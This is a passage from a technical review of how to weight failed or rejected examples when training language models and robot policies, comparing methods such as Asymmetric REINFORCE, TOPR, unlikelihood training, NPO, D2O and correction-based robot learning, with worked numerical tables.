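In Asymmetric REINFORCE, Arnal and colleagues train on answers from an older version of the policy and subtract a baseline V from each reward. For an idealised policy with a separate score for every answer, they work out exactly where training ends. If V is below the average reward of the stored answers, the final probability of answer y is

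π(y) = max(0, μ(y)·(r(y) − V) − τ) / (average reward − V)

where μ(y) is the probability that the old policy gave to y, r(y) is its reward, and τ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the old policy gives two right answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and two wrong ones with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.4.

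| V | Alpha | First right answer | Second right answer | Both wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.17 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A negative alpha means that training copies the wrong answers too, but less strongly than the right ones. At alpha = 0, imitating the right answers has already eliminated the wrong ones, so in this example penalizing failures further only reduces variety. A real network shares its weights between problems and has to answer new ones, so it may still benefit from the failures.

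When V reaches the average reward (here an alpha of 0.67, which is P/N), the policy ends up giving only the first right answer. Above that, the answer it settles on depends on where training starts and can be wrong. With V at 0.7, for example, a policy that already gives the rarer wrong answer almost every time will end up always giving it.

Arnal and colleagues' guarantee that the policy improves when V is below the average also holds over repeated rounds, in which the trained policy supplies the answers for the next round. But the policy may still lose the best answer if V is only slightly below the average, and a very low V makes learning slow.

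They first checked this with a simulated choice among 100 options, where the old policy's average reward was about 0.54. In a single round, no baseline raised the policy's reward above about 0.89, although the best option was worth 0.999. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less. When the baseline was at or above the average reward, the policy settled on one mediocre option and never recovered.

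They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, two small language models, on MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students. A copy of the model, updated every 250 training steps, wrote eight answers to each problem. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the baseline was the average of the eight rewards plus a shift. Training accuracy tended to rise as the shift went from −0.5 towards 0, and test accuracy also rose, though less. With Llama and a shift of exactly 0, accuracy collapsed at the very end of training, and larger shifts made it collapse sooner. When the team compared seven runs at 0 with seven at −0.1, all the runs at 0 collapsed, so the team suggests a shift of about −0.1.

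The next table converts these shifts to alpha.

| Shift | Alpha with 2 of 8 right | Alpha with 4 of 8 right | Alpha with 6 of 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 2.33 |
| 0 (alpha = P/N) | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 1.22 | 4 |

So the advice to limit the weight on failures still allows an alpha above 2 on a problem that the model usually solves. Alpha must stay below P/N, but the margin can be small. With half the answers right, an alpha of 0.82 was stable and an alpha of 1 was not. The sign of the shift is therefore easy to get wrong, and the wrong sign can make training collapse. *Don't Let Gains FADE* gives the recommended shift as 0.01, which is on the side where Arnal and colleagues' runs collapsed.

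A large negative shift can train the model to copy wrong answers. For example, with one right answer in eight and a shift of −0.5, the baseline is −1.25, so a wrong answer has a value of +0.25.

These results apply to a deliberately simple method. GRPO also uses the average reward as its baseline, but it limits how far each update can move the policy. The collapse at a shift of 0 therefore doesn't mean GRPO would collapse under the same conditions.

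*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO on out-of-date answers. In one setting, Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. Its largest gain was on MATH500, a subset of MATH, where it scored 79.2% against GRPO's 70.2%. But it did worse than GRPO on all three sets of problems from the AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions. On AIME 2025, for example, it scored 14.2% against 18.5%. Lowering the baseline seems to have improved the average in this setting but lowered scores on the competition problems.

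It's also unclear whether the lower baseline helps because it weakens the push from failures or because it keeps the policy close to the old one. Lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding imitation of every stored answer. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* puts Asymmetric REINFORCE in the same family as the Kimi team's method, which instead adds a squared penalty to REINFORCE. If both work, restraining the policy may matter more than the balance between successes and failures. The earlier argument from Cao and colleagues about answers the data don't cover also supports this explanation.

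Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence on training, either. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that an answer's contribution to the loss is its weight multiplied by its negative log-probability under the current policy. Suppose the negative log-probability averages 0.2 per word for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones, because the policy has moved away from the wrong ones. The failures then contribute three times as much to the loss as the successes, with the same total weight. With stored answers, this imbalance can grow during training while alpha stays constant.

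### Making the push fade

Le Roux and colleagues' method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), changes the weight on each wrong answer as training goes on. Right answers keep their full weight, while the push from a wrong answer y gets the factor

min(π(y) / μ(y), 1)

If the new policy gives a wrong answer a tenth of the probability that the old policy gave it, alpha for that answer is 0.1. If it gives a thousandth, alpha is 0.001, so the push against the answer shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely.

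The factor is the importance weight described earlier, capped at 1. Applying it only to failures makes their effect on training much like that of fresh failures, without reducing the effect of right answers that the policy rarely gives.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems on which plain REINFORCE collapsed. Trained on the same stored answers, TOPR kept improving and did better than DPO. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy, soon stopped improving because most of the stored answers fell outside its limits. Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced the number of answers that didn't state a result in the required form.

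The failures contributed to this. Training on only the right answers was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy. Much of the difference came from hard problems. When the model trained on the failures too, there were fewer test problems that it solved rarely or never.

Le Roux and colleagues then varied the balance. They built one dataset of 50,000 answers with 10% right and another with 50% right, and used the baseline to set the successes' share of the total weight anywhere from 1% to 100%. Accuracy was highest with a share of around 10–20% in both datasets, and it fell markedly when the share rose above 50%. They found roughly the same best share on MATH. The same share corresponds to very different alphas:

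| Right answers in the data | P/N | Alpha for a 20% share | Alpha for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 9 |

In both datasets the best alpha is between four and nine times P/N, far above the point at which Arnal and colleagues' models collapsed. These weights don't include TOPR's fading factor, which reduces a mistake's effect on training once the policy moves away from it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that stored failures should have little weight.

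Adding more real failures worked slightly better than using the baseline to increase their weight. Le Roux and colleagues therefore sampled 64 answers to each problem, kept only the first right one, and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. After several rounds on GSM8K, accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled answers uniformly. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where right answers were scarce and discarding them did more harm.

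Abdolmaleki and colleagues' PMPO instead limits the push away from failures by penalizing departures from a reference policy. This penalty let language models learn from failures alone (an infinite alpha). But that result doesn't show that failures are enough, because the penalty also trains the policy to keep imitating the reference.

### Fresh answers

Zhu and colleagues trained one model using only its right answers and another using only its wrong ones. They sampled eight answers for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and made four updates on each batch before sampling new answers.

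They scored the models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@8 is still 50%, while the second's is 99.6%.

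The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics.

| Training | Alpha | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Successes only | 0 | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| GRPO | P/N | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 10 | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
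| Failures only | infinite | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |

Training on failures alone raised accuracy nearly as much as GRPO did, and the model could solve at least as many problems in 256 attempts (pass@256) as before training. Training on successes alone also raised accuracy, but left the model able to solve fewer problems in 256 attempts.

The trained models differ little in accuracy, and some of the pass@256 differences are weak evidence. On the 30 AIME problems, Weighted REINFORCE leads GRPO by only two problems and failures-only training by one. The gap on MATH between training on successes only (91.2%) and on failures only (96.9%) is stronger evidence.

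This is also weak evidence for an alpha of 10, because Zhu and colleagues report only one setting between failures only and ordinary REINFORCE. They also gave GRPO a small penalty for moving away from the reference policy but left it out when training on only one kind of answer, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of alpha.

How much failures help depends on the starting model. The second model Zhu and colleagues trained, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which they turned off for training. Training on failures alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it already achieved with thinking turned on, while training on successes alone didn't improve it. The failures probably helped the model use an ability it already had. The study used mainly Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and a weaker model might gain much less.

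Failures-only training also got worse after hundreds of updates, even though the answers were fresh. Weighted REINFORCE didn't, so a small weight on successes seems to have been enough to prevent the decline.

Xu and colleagues followed this work with AGPO, which also gives failures more weight than successes. They agree that training on failures alone suits weak models poorly, because it needs a model that already has a good idea of the right answer. With the fixed extra penalty on wrong answers described earlier, alpha is at least 0.9 when a quarter of the answers are right and at least 4.7 when three quarters are. Xu and colleagues report higher accuracy and better pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks. But AGPO also changes how much weight right answers get on easy and hard problems, so we can't tell from its overall results how much the fixed penalty contributed.

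### Weights from 0.05 to 5

In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the weights more systematically, on a task without a simple checker. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer patients' questions from two Chinese medical datasets, RJUA on urology and the more general CMD. The reward for each answer combined its format, its similarity to a reference answer and another language model's rating of its reasoning. The model wrote four answers to each question, and those below the group's average reward counted as failures.

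They kept one weight at 1 and set the other to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 1 or 5. The table shows two measures of similarity to the reference answer, each from 0 to 1. Rouge-L measures shared wording, and the reranker, a neural network, measures similarity in meaning.

| Alpha | Weights (success, failure) | RJUA: Rouge-L / reranker | CMD: Rouge-L / reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.293 / 0.940 | 0.147 / 0.688 |
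| 0.05 | 1, 0.05 | 0.299 / 0.933 | 0.160 / 0.749 |
| 0.1 | 1, 0.1 | 0.232 / 0.922 | 0.158 / 0.724 |
| 0.2 | 1, 0.2 | 0.274 / 0.931 | 0.170 / 0.763 |
| 0.2 | 5, 1 | 0.302 / 0.970 | 0.173 / 0.752 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.301 / 0.970 | 0.184 / 0.787 |
| 5 | 1, 5 | 0.335 / 0.976 | 0.187 / 0.793 |
| 5 | 0.2, 1 | 0.337 / 0.983 | 0.186 / 0.754 |
| 10 | 0.1, 1 | 0.322 / 0.958 | 0.185 / 0.808 |
| 20 | 0.05, 1 | 0.263 / 0.903 | 0.194 / 0.778 |
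| infinite | 0, 1 | 0.327 / 0.971 | 0.194 / 0.792 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the best alpha is about 5. That fits the results on RJUA, where both settings with an alpha of 5 did well. But on CMD, an alpha of 10 had the best reranker score, and an alpha of 20 tied with using only failures for the best Rouge-L score.

Settings with the same alpha scored differently, which is a reason for caution about any exact value. On RJUA, the two settings with an alpha of 0.2 differ by 0.028 in Rouge-L and 0.039 in reranker score. On CMD, the two settings with an alpha of 5 differ by 0.039 in reranker score. These gaps are about as large as many of the differences between alphas. They could come from chance or from the larger training steps that larger weights produce. The data do support the broader conclusion that an alpha well below 1 usually lowered these scores.

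Even that conclusion depends on the measure. When a language model judged the answers on CMD, successes-only training scored 0.783, GRPO 0.649 and failures-only training 0.544. Failures-only training also had the lowest judged score of the three on RJUA. The judge's prompt covered criteria such as medical accuracy and safety, which similarity to a reference answer may miss. The table of weights doesn't include the judge's scores, so it shows only that an alpha of 5 is best for similarity to the reference.

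Large alphas also made training less steady. With a failure weight of 5, the reward rose highest but fluctuated a lot late in training. Zeng and colleagues' method, EAPO, therefore changes alpha during training according to the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words. By default, alpha is 5 while the entropy is at its starting level, 10 if it halves and 2.5 if it doubles. EAPO's training curves were steadier, but its average score on RJUA was 0.664, compared with 0.662 for failures only and 0.661 for a fixed alpha of 10. This gain is very small, although Zeng and colleagues claim a substantial one.

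### Why failures might keep answers varied

Zhu et al. and Zeng et al. explain their results similarly. Training on successes concentrates the policy's probability on the right answers it happened to sample, while training on failures leaves probability spread over its other options. In both studies, entropy fell quickly when the model trained only on successes and stayed much higher when it trained only on failures.

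One training step shows the difference. Suppose a policy gives the right answers A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and the wrong answer C with probability 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, each possible sample changes the probabilities as follows.

| Sampled answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A, reinforced | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| B, reinforced | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
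| C, penalised | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Reinforcing A makes B less likely, although B is also right, whereas penalising C makes both right answers more likely. Penalising C raises A's probability by a larger factor, so A goes from twice as likely as B to 2.4 times as likely.

However, the usual explanation leaves out the case where the policy samples B instead, and reinforcing it makes B much more likely. Averaged over everything the policy might sample, B's probability rises to about 0.23 when training uses only successes and 0.21 when it uses only failures. So reinforcement raises B's probability on average, but makes it depend more on which answers happen to be sampled. These chance differences can compound, because an answer that gains probability early is more likely to be sampled again.

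If this is the main cause, sampling many more answers per problem should reduce the gap between the two kinds of training. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight and Zeng and colleagues sampled four, so neither group tested this prediction.

Le Roux and colleagues identify a related benefit of training on both right and wrong answers. Suppose a batch contains one of each, and π is the probability of some third answer not in the batch. The right answer lowers the third answer's score by ηπ and the wrong one raises it by alpha·ηπ, where η is the learning rate and alpha is the weight on the wrong answer relative to the right one. At alpha = 1 these effects cancel, so training changes mainly the answers in the batch.

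Penalties can still reduce variety because of the squeezing effect, although fresh samples rarely contain the unlikely mistakes that make the effect severe.

Penalising a model for producing some text may also teach it something about that text. In 2023, Fabien Roger tested this with Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Some passwords appeared only in training examples that penalised the model for producing them, yet the trained model guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. To avoid a particular password, a network may have to store information about it, which it can then use elsewhere. Roger designed the training to make this possible, and the effect was small, so the result is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. But it is a reason not to rely on negative examples to delete information.

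### Problems with no right answer

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that training only on right answers performed nearly as well as GRPO, which also trains on wrong ones. They found that GRPO's main advantage came from discarding problems for which every sampled answer was wrong.

GRPO automatically gives failures no weight when all eight answers to a problem are wrong, because each reward equals the group's average and every answer therefore has a value of zero. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 would push against all eight, with no correct answer in the group to show the model what to do instead. P/N is zero for such a problem, so any alpha above zero exceeds it.

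Zhu and colleagues' Weighted REINFORCE gives every wrong answer a weight of 1, even if the whole group is wrong, and the fixed penalty in Xu and colleagues' AGPO has the same effect. Both papers report good results, which suggests that training on all-wrong groups is not always harmful. Perhaps a strong model can learn from them because its next most likely answer is often right, or because it learns something from similar problems that it does solve.

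Part of the disagreement also comes from how performance is measured. Zhu and colleagues' results agree with Xiong and colleagues' on ordinary accuracy, where successes-only training was 2.2 points behind GRPO on MATH and slightly ahead on the two competition sets. The clear advantage of training on failures appeared when the model had many attempts at each question. An engineer who will use only one answer to each question has much less reason to choose a large alpha than one who will sample hundreds of answers and check them.

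### Does the source of the answers explain the disagreement?

Dividing each study's preferred alpha by P/N allows a fairer comparison.

| Study | Age of the answers | Preferred alpha, relative to P/N | Main restraint on the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | up to 250 updates | slightly below 1 | the low alpha itself |
| Le Roux and colleagues | up to one pass through the data | 4 to 9 | weight fades with the answer's probability |
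| Zhu and colleagues | up to four updates | about 6 at the start | fresh sampling |
| Zeng and colleagues | fresh for each round | 5 | fresh sampling and a small KL penalty |

The figure for Zhu and colleagues assumes that the model's accuracy on the training problems started near its test accuracy of 63%. The figure for Zeng and colleagues uses total feedback, which is equal for successes and failures because GRPO subtracts the average reward.

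Whether the push against a mistake weakens as the mistake becomes rare explains the differences in the best alpha better than the source of the answers does. Le Roux and colleagues trained on stored answers, as Arnal and colleagues did, but their best alpha is much closer to those found with fresh answers. The push weakens with fresh sampling and with TOPR's factor. In Asymmetric REINFORCE, a stored mistake keeps its full weight until the next batch of answers arrives, so alpha has to be small enough for the successes to hold the policy in place.

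Arnal and colleagues' results even fit a preference for failures, up to a point. Accuracy improved as they gave failures more weight, until training became unstable. Stored failures also helped their models, but the method couldn't safely use more of them.

Several results still don't fit. Failures-only training declined after hundreds of updates even with fresh answers, so a fading push doesn't always prevent decline. The judge's scores on CMD favoured successes, although the answers were fresh. It also isn't obvious why the best share of successes should be as low as 10–20% if the push from failures fades properly. Le Roux and colleagues offer explanations based on optimisation, regularisation and generalisation, but their experiments don't separate them.

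These studies also differ in their models, tasks, rewards and limits on each update, any of which could change the best alpha. A more direct test would train one model with one method and vary only alpha and the age of the answers. If the fading explanation is right, the largest safe alpha should fall as the answers get older under plain REINFORCE, but change much less under TOPR.

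## What can replace a single weight on all negative examples?

Several methods can either weaken the push against a bad action once the action has become rare or supply a better action to move towards. Alpha can do neither, but these methods usually need more information or more computation.

### A push that never stops

For discrete actions, the simplest repair is the unlikelihood loss. It replaces the reversed loss on a bad action b, which is log π_b, with

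−log(1 − π_b)

The loss −log(1 − π_b) is the ordinary log-likelihood loss for doing anything other than b. Its minimum is zero, reached when π_b is zero. One step of gradient descent on it lowers the bad action's score by η·π_b, whereas a step on the reversed loss lowers it by η(1 − π_b).

| Probability of the bad action | Fall in its score, reversed loss | Fall in its score, unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
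| 0.99 | 0.01η | 0.99η |
| 0.5 | 0.5η | 0.5η |
| 0.01 | 0.99η | 0.01η |

The unlikelihood loss and the reversed loss have equally large gradients when the policy gives the bad action a probability of 0.5, but at 0.01 the reversed loss's gradient is 99 times as large. The unlikelihood loss has its largest gradient when the policy is almost certain to make the mistake, which is when a correction is most useful.

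The score of every other action i rises by η·πᵢ·π_b/(1 − π_b). Each of these changes equals the reversed loss's change times π_b/(1 − π_b), the odds of the bad action. The unlikelihood loss is therefore a reversed loss whose alpha shrinks automatically as the bad action becomes less likely. Each step still has the same direction, so the unlikelihood loss slows the squeezing effect but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, five passes with the reversed loss raised the first action to 0.98 and nearly eliminated the second. Five passes with the unlikelihood loss give 0.66, 0.29 and 0.06.

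The fading push also removes the P/N threshold for an action that appears only as a mistake. The earlier state had six good examples of the first action, three of the second and twelve bad examples of the third. At alpha = 1, the reversed loss eliminated the second action. With the unlikelihood loss, the best policy gives the three actions probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however many bad examples of the third there are.

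*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed this loss to stop language models repeating themselves. The negative examples at each position were the words already in the passage, except the correct next word, so nobody had to label them. In another version, the model wrote its own continuations, and training penalised words in repeated phrases. The table shows the share of four-word sequences in the model's text that were repeats, along with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

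| Training | Repeats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Penalties on earlier words | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Penalties on the model's own repeats | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Penalising the model's own repeats reduced repetition more than penalising earlier words did, and it didn't worsen perplexity. Many earlier words are good words that just didn't come next, so they are weaker evidence of a mistake. Crowdworkers preferred the text from the model with both penalties to the ordinary model's text in 82% of comparisons.

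*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the version that penalises earlier words because it can make irrelevant words more likely, and because the penalty on one word depends on the other penalised words. By the formula above, if two bad words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the second word's own penalty lowers its score by 0.1η, but the first word's penalty raises it by 0.15η.

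The unlikelihood loss also needs a true probability, which can't exceed 1. A Gaussian policy over steering angles gives a density, which can exceed 1, so an engineer would have to divide the angles into bins. The exponential loss from the driving study is one attempt to make the push fade without bins. For whole answers from a language model, the probability can be too small. An answer with a log-probability of −100 has a probability of less than 10⁻⁴³, so an unlikelihood loss on the whole answer would have almost no effect.

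### Fading relative to a starting point

Negative preference optimization (NPO) solves the problem with long answers by comparing each answer's probability with its probability under a reference policy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it by removing the preferred answer from DPO. The loss on a bad answer is

(2/β)·log[1 + (π/π_ref)^β]

Its push is the reversed loss's push multiplied by

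2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

This factor is 1 at the start, when the two policies are the same, and falls as the answer becomes less likely, much like the tapering that Le Roux and colleagues use. The constant β sets how fast it falls. If every word of a 200-word answer becomes 5% less likely, the factor falls to about 0.00007 when β is 1 but only to 0.53 when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches the plain reversed loss.

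NPO comes from machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The usual unlearning method is the reversed loss, known there as gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple classifier's parameters drift from their starting point under both methods, but far more slowly under NPO. The drift is proportional to the number of steps under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

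NPO was tested on TOFU, a collection of questions about 200 invented authors. A language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, first learned about all 200 and then had to forget some of them. Forgetting was measured with a statistical test that compares the model's outputs with those of a model that had never learned about those authors. A p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting, though it shows only that the test didn't detect a difference between the models. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retained data was the only method that passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Under gradient ascent, the model soon produced gibberish.

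NPO makes alpha fade, but the engineer still has to choose where it starts. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the retained data from 0 to 2, the model forgot better, but at 5 it forgot less well than at 2. They used a weight of 5 to make the model forget half of the authors, and 12 to make it forget 90%. Each loss is an average over its own dataset, so alpha starts at one fifth of P/N in the first case and one twelfth in the second.

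NPO also doesn't specify what should replace the bad output. After training, the model gave fluent but factually wrong answers to questions about the authors it had been trained to forget. That is fine for unlearning, but a driving policy trained not to swerve still has to choose another action.

### Using the model's own answers

Distributional dispreference optimization (D2O) gets a direction from the model itself. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers using only answers that people had rejected. They argue that the preferred answers in preference datasets are often unreliable, and found that some were toxic.

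For each prompt, the model writes K answers of its own. Write r(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which measures how much more likely an answer y has become since training began. In the form that Duan and colleagues tested, the loss is

−log σ(β·[average r of the model's own answers] − β·r(rejected answer))

This has the same form as the DPO loss, but it replaces the single preferred answer with an average over many answers. If one of these K answers is harmful, the others dilute its effect.

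Alpaca 7B, a small instruction-following model, was trained on about 14,000 prompts with K set to 11. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Training | Win rate against the original model | Harmfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed loss on rejected answers | 20.1% | 1.21 |
| DPO on human pairs | 32.4% | −1.02 |
| D2O without the model's own answers | 34.3% | −0.91 |
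| DPO with the model's own answers as preferred | 52.4% | −2.97 |
| D2O | 61.8% | −4.27 |

Without the model's own answers, D2O has the same loss as NPO, up to a constant factor. Adding those answers nearly doubled the win rate, so most of the benefit came from giving the model answers to move towards. D2O lowered a separate helpfulness score from −11.9 to −13.2, although DPO on human pairs lowered it slightly more.

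The method needs no human examples of good answers, but it needs a model that can already produce them. Duan and colleagues added instructions, including moral ones, to the prompts when they sampled the model's answers. The win rate fell to 21.8% without those instructions. A policy trained only on examples of a driver swerving would have no comparable source of good actions. The method also must generate 11 answers for every rejected one.

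### A missing direction

In robotics, a person can show a robot what to do instead by taking over when it is about to do something wrong. The recording then contains both the robot's action and the person's action for the same state. Behavioural cloning on the person's action, as in DAgger, gives the policy a definite target.

This assumes that the correction was the right action, and not merely a better one. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats a correction only as more acceptable than what the robot had planned. A paired comparison expresses that weaker claim. If a⁻ is the rejected action, a⁺ is the correction and ℓ is the imitation loss, the paired loss is

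−log σ(β·[ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)])

The DPO loss has the same form.

The example from Beck and colleagues shows what the extra action contributes. The bad action is −1, the best is 1 and the output is −2. On its own, the bad example pushed the output left. Now suppose a labeller supplies the correction 1. With squared error, the bracket becomes

(−1 − μ)² − (1 − μ)² = 4μ

The loss always falls as μ rises, so the output moves right. If the labeller had supplied only 0, which is better than −1 but not the best action, the bracket would be 1 + 2μ and the output would still move right. Cloning that correction would have stopped the output at 0.

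However, a pair keeps pushing the policy even after its output reaches the correction. With β = 1 and a correction of 1, the push at an output of 1 is about 2% of its size at −2, but it still points right. Engineers therefore usually add an ordinary imitation loss to hold the policy in place.

A paired loss also constrains only the order of the two actions, so a policy can satisfy it while giving a high probability to other poor actions, as Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025) stress in *From Action Labels to Sets*. For example, a policy that takes the preferred action 1.9% of the time, the rejected one 0.1% and a third, terrible one 98% still makes the preferred action 19 times as likely as the rejected one. For the same reason, DPO can make the preferred answer itself less likely, which is called likelihood displacement.

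CLIC converts each correction into a set of acceptable actions and trains the policy to choose from that set. In one version, the set contains every action closer to the correction than to the robot's action. If the robot steers at 0.3 and the person corrects it to −0.1, every angle below 0.1 is acceptable. If the robot later steers at −0.2 in the same state and the person corrects it to 0, every angle above −0.1 is acceptable. Only angles between −0.1 and 0.1 satisfy both corrections. The method also works with seven joints, because a correction specifies a direction in all seven at once.

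CLIC's set has to contain a good action, and it won't if the person overcorrects too far. In one dimension, a correction more than twice as large as necessary excludes the best action. CLIC can also make the set a ball around the correction, which suits a teacher who shows a whole action instead of a direction. Li and colleagues report that CLIC matched the best existing methods when corrections were accurate and was substantially more robust when they were noisy or incomplete.

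### Do pairs help a real robot?

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of rejected and executed motions on a robot arm that picked up a banana, folded a towel, put a carrot in a pot and put a lemon in a drawer. The operator wore a headset that showed the motion the policy had planned for the next 1.5 seconds, and took over if it looked wrong. While the operator steered, the policy kept planning from the robot's current state. The system stored each rejected plan with the motion the robot made from the same state.

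The method, called PHIL, trains on these pairs and on the original demonstrations. With a diffusion policy, which generates a motion by gradually removing noise from a random one, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of trials on average. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, succeeded in 44.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because PHIL learned from corrections made with the preview and HG-DAgger from corrections made without it.

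A smaller set of tests separates the two. The table averages the success rates over the four tasks, with 25 trials of each.

| Corrections | Cloning the corrections | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture | 52% | 12% |

On the corrections made with the preview, training on pairs beat cloning by 14 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from the towel and carrot tasks. On the corrections made without it, pairs did slightly worse than cloning, and on the mixture they did very badly. Cloning the mixture worked almost as well as pairs did at their best. The cause of the poor result on the mixture is unclear, but it shows that including the rejected action can do harm even when a better action accompanies it.

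PHIL also requires a lot of human attention, because somebody has to watch the robot throughout and take over before it makes a mistake. The driver's finished recording can't provide such pairs, although the labeller's steering corrections in the driving study came close to doing so.

### Several good actions

Sometimes a policy trained on good actions combines two of them into a bad one. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left, at −0.5, and half on the right, at 0.5. A policy trained with squared error outputs the average, 0, and hits the obstacle.

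Marking that collision as bad doesn't help. The good and bad actions both average 0, so any alpha below P/N leaves the output unchanged. Above P/N, the output goes to the maximum steering angle on one side.

Bateman, Tyrrell and Zhu (2026), in *Addressing Ambiguity in Imitation Learning through Product of Experts based Negative Feedback*, keep a whole distribution over paths and multiply it by a second distribution that is low wherever the robot failed. In simplified notation, the new policy is

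π_new(a) ∝ π(a)·[u − m(a)·π_bad(a)]

where π_bad is a distribution fitted to the failed run and u is a constant. The mask m(a) is 1 where feedback may change the policy and 0 where it may not. For probabilities to stay positive, u has to be at least as large as the masked π_bad everywhere.

Suppose the policy goes left, straight and right with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. It goes straight and crashes, and π_bad is 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. With u = 1 and no masking, the multipliers are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.95. The new probabilities are 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43, and after another identical failure they are 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Left and right gain equally, and neither moves further out than the demonstrations. Multiplication only removes probability from the failed option, and rescaling returns it to the others in proportion to what they had. (The MultiDonut density has the same structure.)

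The mask keeps the method from penalising the parts of a failed run that were fine. Every path shares the same start and end, so pushing the policy away from a whole failed run would damage its behaviour at both. Bateman and colleagues divide the space into blocks and exempt any block that at least half of the demonstrations pass through. They report that the success rate drops dramatically if the method penalises the whole run.

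In simulation, the robot had to go over or under one obstacle, or through a slalom with five gaps followed by four. A person marked each failure, and the system updated the policy up to five times. On the single obstacle, the success rate with two demonstrations rose from 0% to 60%. In the slalom, the success rate reached 50% after three updates. The method improved faster than cloning with a negative weight on failed runs, and faster than a version that added the distributions instead of multiplying them.

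The next experiment used a real robot arm to move a cube past a box. All three methods improved there too. For its own method, the paper reports an increase in success rate from 30% to 80% in one passage and from 10% to 100% in another. Each success rate comes from only ten runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The method needs a policy whose probabilities the engineer can calculate and multiply across the whole space. That is easy for a path on a small grid or the next word of a language model, but much harder for seven joints. The method also can't introduce a good action to which the policy gives zero probability, because multiplying leaves it at zero. FNet, the driving study's feedback predictor, doesn't have that limit because it can score any angle on its list.

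### Forgetting useful behaviour

Deleting a rejected answer wastes whatever was right in it, and pushing the policy away from it can make the policy forget those parts. Conditional training avoids both problems by turning the mark into an input. The engineer labels each example "good" or "bad" and trains the policy with the ordinary loss on all of them:

−log π(a | s, label)

When in use, the policy always receives the label "good". Nothing in the loss pushes the policy away from any action, so the loss has a lower limit and there is no alpha to tune.

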